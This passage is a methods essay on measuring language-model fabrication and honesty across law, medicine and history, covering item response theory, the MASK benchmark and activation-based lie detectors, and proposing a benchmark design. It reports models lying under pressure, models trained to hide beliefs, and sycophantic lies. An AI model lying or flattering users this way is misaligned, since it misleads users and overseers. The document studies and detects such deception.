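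| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | Refusal, a helpful answer or a truthful answer, depending on the benchmark | None; it looks for factors across benchmarks |

Analysts can't fill the gap by rescoring the MMLU data, because the leaderboard recorded only whether each answer was right and the format required models to choose an option. A wrong choice may reflect a misconception, or a guess the model would not have made if it could have abstained.

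The TruthfulQA responses are closer to what such a test needs, since the benchmark includes questions about law and health and nearly 200 models have answered them. But the questions are built on misconceptions, so a gap between law and health might only show that the misconceptions its writers found were more tempting in one field than in the other.

Newer and harder benchmarks often have results from too few models to test invariance. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) applies IRT to 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. A single general factor dominates the results, but the paper recommends a larger sample of models for testing invariance. Engineering questions separate the strongest models best but make up only 4% of the benchmark, while the largest domains, mathematics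 and the humanities and social sciences, contribute relatively little to this separation. Two leading models could therefore score similarly in mathematics because the questions separate them poorly, even if their abilities differ as much there as in engineering.

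## Honesty tests and evidence from inside models

Honesty tests compare a model's statements with its beliefs, so a mistake in a reference answer can't distort the result. But the tester first has to find out what the model believes, which may be harder in some fields than in others.

### How MASK measures honesty

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, present 1,500 examples, each about a factual claim such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

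1. **Elicit the belief.** The tester asks the model about the claim three times in neutral terms. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter, the tester also asks two related questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
2. **Apply pressure.** In a separate conversation, a prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement.
3. **Compare.** A grading model works out what each response asserts, and a program compares the two. If they differ, the model has lied. If the model avoids the issue under pressure, the response counts as evasive.

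The true answer matters only for a separate accuracy score. The automated pipeline agreed with the researchers' hand labels 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples.

Under pressure, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty, so the two scores measure different things.

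Some later models lie much less. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, the highest honesty score is 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of 88% for gpt-oss-120b but only about 45% for the other models it compares. In *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, most of the new models tested still fit the trend of honesty falling as training computation increases, but two were far more honest than the trend predicts.

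MASK sorts its examples by the kind of pressure, such as a request for disinformation or a draft that already contains a falsehood, not by field of knowledge. A tester who added fields would face the identification problem again, with pressure in place of difficulty, because the legal prompts might put more pressure on a model to lie than the medical ones. The strength of the pressure also depends on how the prompts were written, and according to Scale Labs, the writers developed them against seven particular models.

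### When the belief check removes more items in one domain

MASK's main honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. A model without a stable belief can't lie by MASK's definition, so ignorance raises the score. Ren and colleagues' figures for two models show how large this effect can be.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 13.9% | 47.6% |
| Lie | 13.1% | 26.6% |
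| Evasive or no belief | 73.0% | 25.8% |
| Honesty score (share without a lie) | 86.9% | 73.4% |
| Honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies | 51% | 64% |

The small Llama model has the better honesty score only because it rarely both holds a belief and makes a clear statement about it. *Smarter Models Lie Less* criticizes the score for this reason. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong, a reader proposed the measure in the last row. A member of the MASK team replied that they had also calculated a score without the no-belief examples, but left it out of the main results because they weren't sure it was fair to drop different examples for different models.

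Dropping different numbers of examples from different fields raises the same concern. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer to a yes-or-no question with probability q each time. The chance that it gives the same answer three times is

q³ + (1 − q)³

This is 86% when q is 0.95 and 37% when q is 0.7. If the model's answers are typically that much less stable in law than in medicine, the check will remove more than four times as many legal examples as medical ones. It also lets through a quarter of pure guesses, although the two related questions should catch some of these.

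Some evidence suggests that the stability of models' beliefs differs between fields. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. For each statement P that a model believed, they added another statement x that the model did not reject, in the form "Given x, P", and counted how often the belief in P survived across different choices of x. Across 12 models, the median survival rate was 88% for the locations of cities, 74% for word definitions and 71% for the uses of medicines. Less stable beliefs also tended to shift more when the researchers challenged the models in conversation.

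The survival rates may not be fully comparable, because the researchers set the threshold for belief separately for each model and field. A lower threshold for cities would make beliefs about them look more stable. But Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found a related pattern with a different test. They told 21 models to treat statements about invented things as true, then checked which true statements the models stopped accepting. Many of these statements were ambiguous or involved technical terms or obscure concepts. So a belief check would probably remove more examples from a field with many technical or obscure facts.

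Leaving out the no-belief examples doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose medicine and law each have 50 well-known claims and 50 obscure ones. All the well-known claims pass the check for a stable belief, but only 40 of the obscure medical claims and 10 of the obscure legal ones do. When the model has a stable belief, it lies on 20% of the well-known claims and 60% of the obscure ones in both fields, and it is never evasive.

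| | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a stable belief | 90 | 60 |
| Lies about well-known claims | 10 | 10 |
| Lies about obscure claims | 24 | 6 |
| Honesty score, all claims | 66% | 84% |
| Honesty score, only claims with a stable belief | 62% | 73% |

The model behaves the same way in both fields, but its honesty score is 18 points higher in law. Leaving out claims the model has no belief about only reduces the gap to 11 points, because the remaining legal claims are mostly well known. Giving well-known and obscure claims equal weight would make the score 60% in both fields. However, the rate for obscure legal claims would come from only ten examples, with a margin of error of about 30 points.

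We don't know whether real models lie more about obscure facts than about well-known ones. If they lied equally often about both, leaving out the claims a model has no belief about would be enough. Ren and colleagues suggest that the kind of fact matters, because larger models seem to lie more often than not about the additional facts they know.

The strictness of the check also affects how many examples remain. According to the replication project, one widely used implementation of MASK originally applied a stricter check than the paper did, and 274 of the 1,000 public examples need no check because the prompt supplies the facts. A tester could use this format to compare fields without losing examples, such as by giving a model a client's contract or a patient's test results and pressing it to misstate them. Such a test would not show whether the model is honest about what it learned in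 training.

Another option is to detect lies from a model's internal activations. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving tested this on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The models' written reasoning showed that they held the belief they denied. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted. Random guessing would score 0.5.

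| Detector | Balanced accuracy on trained lying |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the written reasoning | 0.82 |
| New activation probe | 0.65 |
| Older activation probe and a classifier based on word probabilities | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The detectors that don't use the written reasoning had reached 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie. The study also describes a circularity in testing lie detectors, since researchers need models known to believe the opposite of what they say, and establishing that is already a form of lie detection. The first detector's result is probably too favourable, because the researchers selected models whose beliefs were readable in their reasoning.

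### Whether detectors of fabrication work in other domains

Activations might show when a model is fabricating, even if they can't yet show what it believes. If the same internal signal accompanied fabrication in law and in medicine, testers could use it to compare fabrication in the two fields.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied a set of neurons, less than 0.1% of those in a model's feed-forward layers, whose activity predicts wrong answers. Using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a detector on these neurons in each of six domains and tested each detector in all six. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

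| Training domain | Task | AUROC in the same domain | Average AUROC in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Trivia questions | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Law | Choosing the correct holding of a court case | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Finance | Classifying the sentiment of financial statements | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Science | Multiple-choice school exam questions | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Morality | Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.85 | 0.57 |
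| Code | Detecting security flaws | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The average AUROC fell from 0.78 within a domain to 0.56 in other domains. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in the neurons. But the task changed along with the subject, as the table shows. They also count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment or a missed security flaw.

The detector transferred best between law and science, at 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both fields require structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both tasks are multiple-choice, so the detector may have learned something about how models choose between options.

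Some detectors did worse than chance in a new domain. One trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi see this as evidence that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. The answer format could also produce this result, since both tasks have two possible answers. Suppose a detector only registers whether the model answered "yes". Its AUROC is then

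½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers that are "yes" − share of right answers that are "yes")

The detector scores 0.80 in a domain where 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right answers are "yes", and 0.20 in a domain where those shares are reversed. It detects nothing about fabrication in either domain.

The selected neurons also vary within a single domain. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a detector with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected in either run were selected in both. Finding different neurons in law and science is therefore weak evidence that the causes of error differ. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, so they seem to indicate errors without doing much to cause them.

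### Different baselines in different domains

A detector can also fail across domains because its scores have a different baseline in each. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B right and wrong numerical answers in three domains and calculated several statistics from its activations. The hidden score measures how spread out the words' representations are. The attention score measures how much weight the model gives each word when processing that same word. The table shows the best result for the largest errors.

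| Domain | Best statistic | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Hidden score, tied with a related measure | 30 | 0.92 |
| Years of historical events | Attention score | 16 | 0.75 |
| Counting words | Attention score | 16 | 0.65 |
| All three together | Attention score | 30 | 0.60 |

A detector tuned on multiplication would therefore use the wrong statistic and the wrong layer for history. The result for the combined data is also low because average scores differ more between domains than between right and wrong answers. If right and wrong answers averaged 10 and 12 in multiplication but 20 and 22 in history, a single threshold would mostly separate the two subjects. In measurement invariance terms, the intercepts differ. This may help explain why Cherif's detection thresholds in *HalluScan* did not carry over between datasets.

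Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with altered versions. They changed the number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, calculated the statistic for each version, and measured how many standard deviations the original's value was from their average. For the smallest errors in the combined data, this raised the hidden score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96, revealing a signal that worked in all three domains but had been obscured by differences between them.

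The correction may work less well outside this experiment. The researchers wrote the responses themselves, and when an answer is wrong by 1, 2 or 5, one of the altered versions is the right answer. Legal answers are also harder to alter systematically than numbers.

### Better transfer in other studies

Detectors carry over better in several other studies. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish lies from honest answers on one of three subjects (geography, science or history), then tested it on the other two. It scored a perfect 1.00 in all six cases. The study used one small model and 12 facts per subject. It also did not test transfer between formats, so the probe may have learned some feature the lies shared other than dishonesty.

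In *Grounding Probes* (2026), detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The training data contained no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores. But it did contain summaries, so training on one type of task does not always lead to high scores on the same type of task in another dataset.

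Transfer also depends on the detector. *TriLens* (2026) tested three detectors on the same four benchmarks. Its own detector, which measures how uncertain the model's predictions are at each layer, fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on benchmarks it was not trained on. An older detector, SAPLMA, fell from 0.78 to 0.68. How well one detector transfers is therefore not a reliable guide to whether fabrication itself differs between fields. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports that truthfulness scores learned from 292 general examples remained useful in a medical model, although it tested only one such model.

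In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to examine five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but did barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies. A detector can therefore fail in a new domain even when that domain shares a signal with the one it was trained on.

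Ying and colleagues also found domain-specific signals alongside the shared ones. After they removed the shared signals from the activations, new probes still worked in their own domain but performed near chance in others.

### Different causes, or a detector that learned the subject

If a detector transfers poorly between law and medicine, fabrication may have different causes in the two fields. For example, a model might mostly guess in medicine but confidently repeat misconceptions in law. A detector that responds to uncertainty would then catch the medical errors and miss the legal ones. Alternatively, the detector may have learned which topics or answer formats went with errors in its training data. Four tests would help separate these explanations.

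| Test | If the causes differ | If the detector learned the subject or format |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same task format in both fields | Transfer stays poor | Transfer improves if format was the problem |
| Train on right and wrong answers to the same questions | Transfer stays poor | Transfer improves, because the topic no longer predicts errors |
| Train on many fields and test on one left out | Transfer stays poor if that field has a cause of its own | Transfer improves as the training fields become more varied |
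| Change the signal inside the model | Fabrication changes mainly in the field where the detector was trained | Fabrication barely changes in any field |

Yeats and colleagues' results favour the second explanation for their three domains, since comparing versions of the same answer restored the signal. Vaddi and Vaddi's detectors also fit it better, because switching off the neurons the detectors used had almost no effect. However, the signal could be spread over many other neurons, in which case switching off those few would matter little.

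The joint probe of Ying and colleagues is only a partial version of the third test, because they trained it on every domain on which they tested it. They note that it could have combined several domain-specific signals. Their version of the fourth test suggests partly different causes. Strengthening the domain-specific signals in Llama 3.1 8B raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while strengthening the general signal lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the test used general factual questions, so it can't show whether the causes of fabrication differ between law and medicine.

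## Designing a benchmark whose domain scores can be compared

No published benchmark appears to control question difficulty, checking and abstention together across several fields, but a tester could build one by combining the methods above. Suppose the tester wants to know whether language models fabricate more readily in law, medicine or history.

### Choosing what to estimate

This benchmark is designed for researchers asking whether models behave differently in the three fields, so its questions should differ as little as possible except in field. It is not designed to tell a law firm how often its own questions will get a false answer. The main measure is the hallucination rate among questions the model does not answer correctly. The benchmark also reports accuracy and the hallucination rate across all questions.

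The tester must also decide whether the results should describe only the questions on the benchmark or all questions like them. In their 2026 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". A claim about law as a domain requires generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of error because a different set of law questions would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly across all similar questions.

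Other official guidance also starts from the purpose of the test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that begins with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring and measure its components separately, which here means separating knowledge from willingness to guess. However, this guide is for people who run existing tests and doesn't cover building new ones, or testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which would include fabrication.

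### Writing the questions

Every question fits a template that fixes the type of fact, the answer format, the date and the popularity of the subject.

| Type of fact | Law | Medicine | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | When a court decided a named case | When a regulator approved a named drug | When states signed a named treaty |
| Person | Who wrote a named court opinion | Who first described a named disease | Who commanded the losing side in a named battle |
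| Place | Where a named case began | Where surgeons first performed a named operation | Where delegates signed a named treaty |

The answer to each question is a year or a name. Each field has 18 cells, one for each combination of three types of fact, two periods (before and after 1950) and three popularity bands. With 30 questions per cell, each field has 540 questions. The popularity bands use the same page-view limits in every field, because separate limits would put obscure legal cases in the same band as famous battles.

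The template limits what the results can show. Recalling when a court decided a case is very different from applying the decision to a client's situation, so a gap in scores on these questions might not appear in legal advice.

The tester may remove a question because experts disagree about its answer, but not because a leading model got it right. The choice of question writer can also affect the scores. GPT-5 wrote the questions in AA-Omniscience, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may favour models from the same family. Using several writers, each with an equal share of all three fields, would keep one writer's habits from creating a difference between fields.

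The questions should also come from many separate sources. When Paquin and Jain allowed for the similarity of MMLU questions within a subject, the standard errors of their slopes rose by a median factor of 1.65, as they would if the number of questions were divided by 2.7. A set of 540 questions written in similar blocks might therefore give only as much information as about 200 independent ones.

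### Collecting and checking the answers

The reference group consists of 100 newly qualified lawyers, 100 newly qualified doctors and 100 recent history graduates. The tester gives each person 45 of the 90 questions in their field, five from each cell, so that every question gets 50 answers. Participants answer without looking anything up.

Each model answers all 1,620 questions three times, in separate conversations, with the same instruction about abstaining and the same penalty for errors. When a model abstains, the tester asks for its best guess in another conversation. A correct guess suggests that the model may have known the answer and been cautious. The repeated runs help distinguish guesses from misconceptions. A model that gives the same wrong year three times probably has a stable false belief, while one that gives three different years is probably guessing.

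Averages can hide such differences in consistency. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of the report by Keller and colleagues, compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On the task about tables of penguins, models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, but their success varied more from question to question. The reverse was true on the task about logical fallacies.

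Two grading models then mark every answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or an abstention. Neither should belong to the same family as a model under test, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) recommends. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how to include such favouritism in a model of pairwise comparisons:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B)

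Here σ turns logits into probabilities, θ is a model's ability, γ is the advantage from an answer's position, and λ is the judge's affinity for a model. If two models are equally able and position has no effect, an extra affinity of 0.3 logits for A raises its chance of winning from 50% to 57%.

In each domain, experts check 150 answers that the grading models marked correct and 150 that they marked incorrect, without seeing the marks. They also check answers on which the two grading models disagree. The International Network recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Comparing domains requires such a sample in each one, so that the tester can correct each domain's rate for the grading errors found there.

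Experts should also help to write the grading rules. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) compared experts' answers with GPT-3.5's on 64 questions about medicine and elections. On an automated hallucination score, where higher is worse, the elections expert did better than GPT-3.5 (9.2 against 11.0), but the physician did considerably worse. The physician's answers contained about three times as many factual claims by the score's measure, and no references. When asked what he would cite if he had to, he replied "med school". The score thus penalized a professional habit in one field but not the other, so a tester who used it to compare the fields would partly be measuring how doctors talk to patients. The study was small, with only one expert in each field.

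### How many questions and models

The main measure uses only questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so it becomes less precise as models improve. If a model misses half of the 540 questions in each field and fabricates on about half of those, the difference between two fields has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If it misses only a tenth, the margin grows to 19 points. The public part of AA-Omniscience, with about 100 questions per domain, is too small for such comparisons, because the margin would be 20 points even if a model missed half the questions.

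The number of models needed depends on the analysis. Sun and colleagues found that 12 models of varied ability were enough for stable estimates of difficulty on a single scale. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the uncertainty of item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. Using the probability that a model answers correctly, rather than a single right-or-wrong result, gave the same precision with fewer models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) gets more information from multiple-choice tests by recording which wrong option each model picks, and it produced useful item parameters with only five models.

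Comparing the sizes of models' leads in two fields also requires a link between their scales:

medicine score = α + β × law score + noise

If β is 1, a one-logit lead in law corresponds on average to a one-logit lead in medicine. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) used such equations to link tests rather than fields. It linked two versions of the research group METR's test, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, and it linked MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

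| Link | Systems tested on both | Estimated β (95% interval) | Departure from 1 detectable with 80% power | Systems needed to detect 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR versions 1.0 and 1.1 | 7 | 1.21 (1.02–1.39) | 25% | 31 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | 6 | 0.98 (0.79–1.16) | 25% | 23 |

The last column assumes that new systems would have the same spread of scores and the same noise as the old ones. Choosing models that range from very weak to very strong could reduce the number needed, while near-identical variants of one model would add little information. The calculation also treats scores on the older test as exact, although errors in them would tend to pull β towards zero.

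The slope also depends on the scale, so the tester should choose the scale before seeing the results. For MMLU, the slope is 0.98 in logits, 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the scores.

For law, medicine and history, 36 models with different base models would slightly exceed Costa's higher figure. But adding more models, however many, would not provide the missing constant between the fields, which is part of α.

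### Testing for DIF and item-side invariance

The analyst can examine all the answers with a generalized linear mixed model, the method that Keller and colleagues recommend considering. In this design, it has the form

logit P(correct) = model + domain + (model × domain) + template features + (domain × features) + question

The last term is a random effect for each question. The model × domain term shows whether a model is relatively strong in law, and the domain × features term tests item-side invariance. The domain term contains the missing constant. Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. Their analysis can't show whether the chemistry questions were more demanding or the models knew less chemistry.

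A second version of the mixed model can predict whether a language model fabricates when it doesn't answer correctly. With only 36 language models, testing single questions for DIF between model families would detect only very large effects. The analyst can instead use all 540 questions in each field to test whether a family's advantage differs between fields.

A non-significant result does not establish invariance. For example, the test of Costa's MMLU link had only a 6% chance of detecting a departure as small as the one observed. The tester should set a tolerance in advance, such as 10% for a difference in slopes, and treat the slopes as equal only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within it.

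### Which comparisons the results permit

| Comparison | Example | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Models within a domain | A fabricates less than B in law | A lead larger than its margin of error that also holds on low-DIF questions, and graders that treat both models alike |
| Profiles across domains | A's lead over B is larger in law than in medicine | The evidence above in both fields, β and the feature slopes within the tolerance, and grader errors corrected by field |
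| Average rates as a risk to users | Lawyers get false answers more often than doctors | Representative questions from both professions and grader errors corrected by field, but no invariance |
| Average rates as a property of models | Models know less about law than about medicine | The evidence for comparing profiles, plus outside information that fixes the missing constant |

If model A scores better than model B in law but worse in medicine, the tester can report the reversal without comparing the sizes of the two gaps. This requires only the evidence that supports comparing models within each domain. Ranking many models increases the risk of error. If five equally good models are compared in four adjacent pairs, each at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, treating the tests as independent.

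Suppose the benchmark gives these averages, after correction for grader errors:

| | Law | Medicine | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Models: incorrect | 36% | 27% | 18% |
| Models: abstained | 24% | 18% | 27% |
| Models: hallucination rate per question not answered correctly | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Professionals: correct | 45% | 60% | 60% |

Models answered fewer questions correctly in law than in medicine, but lawyers also scored lower on the law questions than doctors did on the medical ones. The models are about 0.2 logits behind the professionals in both fields. If the lawyers and doctors know their fields equally well, the law questions were harder and the models are no weaker in law. If the template instead made the questions equally difficult, the models are about 0.6 logits weaker in law. The tester should report both results, since the tester can't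 tell from the data which assumption is right.

Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. Suppose the professionals' levels have a standard deviation of one logit, and so does the difference between a question's difficulty for people and for models. With 100 people and 90 questions per field, the constant from the reference group then has a margin of error of about 0.4 logits. Near the middle of the scale, that is about 10 percentage points of accuracy, so the reference group can reveal only large gaps between fields.

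The results for fabrication are clearer. Models gave false answers to 36% of the law questions and 27% of the medical ones, but the rate among questions they didn't answer correctly was 60% in both. Models gave more false answers in law because they missed more questions. Medicine and history had equal accuracy, but this rate was 20 points higher in medicine. For a single model with these results, the margin of error would be about 9 points. Even if a third of the medical answers marked false were actually correct, the rate in medicine would be 18/36, or 50%, still above history's 40%.

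The tester can then use the repeated runs to look for the cause of the gap. If models mostly repeated the same wrong medical answers, the gap probably comes from misconceptions. If their wrong answers kept changing, the models probably guessed more readily in medicine.

### Releasing the individual answers

Other researchers can repeat these checks only if they have the individual answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing them should be the norm, and presents OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, so some have too few for the links that Costa describes.

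The paper analyzes such data for one part of the bAbI benchmark, which tests deduction with questions about which animals fear which others. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers. For example, nearly all the questions with the answer "wolf" fell into one group. The scores therefore partly reflected which animals a model tended to name. A similar habit could create a score gap between medicine and law if models tended to guess recent years and the correct answers were more recent in medicine.

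On MMLU-Pro, the main differences between models seemed to depend more on the kind of task, such as multi-step calculation or recall, than on the academic subject. These descriptions of the differences are tentative, because GPT-5 suggested them and the researchers revised them. The pattern supports using the same types of question in every field, because otherwise a gap in scores between subjects could come from differences in the tasks.

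For the worked design, a useful release would include the exact prompts, model settings, full responses, each grader's mark and the experts' verdicts. It should keep abstentions separate, which the MMLU records do not do.

### Objections and replies

Publishing the questions could let developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. The paper on item-level data argues that releasing them also helps developers filter benchmark questions out of their training data and helps outsiders investigate suspected leaks. It also suggests keeping some questions private, giving access only to verified researchers, or delaying publication.

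In the worked design, the tester could publish 180 questions per field and keep 360 private. If the tester released the private questions' scores and template features without their text, other researchers could repeat the DIF and invariance tests, but they would still need special access to check the answer keys. If models later improved more on the public questions than on the private ones in law, but not in medicine, leaks would be a likely explanation for a change in the gap between the two fields. Defense One (2026) describes a NIST platform, AITE, that also evaluates models on blind data, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

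Cost is another objection. Norman and colleagues put expert fees at several hundred dollars an hour. At $300, one hour from each of the 300 people in the reference group would cost $90,000, and 45 hours of checking answers would add $13,500. Norman and colleagues reply that such costs are tiny compared with the cost of training models, and that many teams can reuse the experts' work for years. Reuse is more realistic for the dated facts in this design than for current law or treatment guidelines, which change. A tester with less money could leave out the reference group and still compare models, profiles and the rate per question not answered correctly. They would lose only the comparison of average knowledge.

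Using language models to imitate the human group would be cheaper, but *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that unadjusted simulations gave poor estimates of how difficult questions are for people. Giving the simulated examinees skill profiles improved the estimates considerably. The method must still be checked against real human data in each field.

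A more basic problem is that people and models may find different questions hard. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for models, and NIST notes that the labels may also be poor guides to what people find hard. Testing a human group still shows how far models are behind lawyers and doctors, but the result is misleading if treated as a measure of how hard the questions are for models. Reporting the gap under both assumptions, as in the example above, shows how much the gap depends on which one is used.

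Finally, removing questions with DIF can remove real content, such as a subject that one model family knows well. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly notes that a question's results may correlate weakly with the total score because the content is varied rather than because the question is faulty. The tester should therefore delete a question only when experts find something wrong with it.

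Low-DIF questions are still useful for checking whether a result is robust. If 20 of the 30 questions in a cell remain and the tester reweights them as Zheng and Yang do, each counts 1.5 times. This keeps the cell's share of the score but loses the content of the ten missing questions, so the tester should publish the full score next to the reweighted one.
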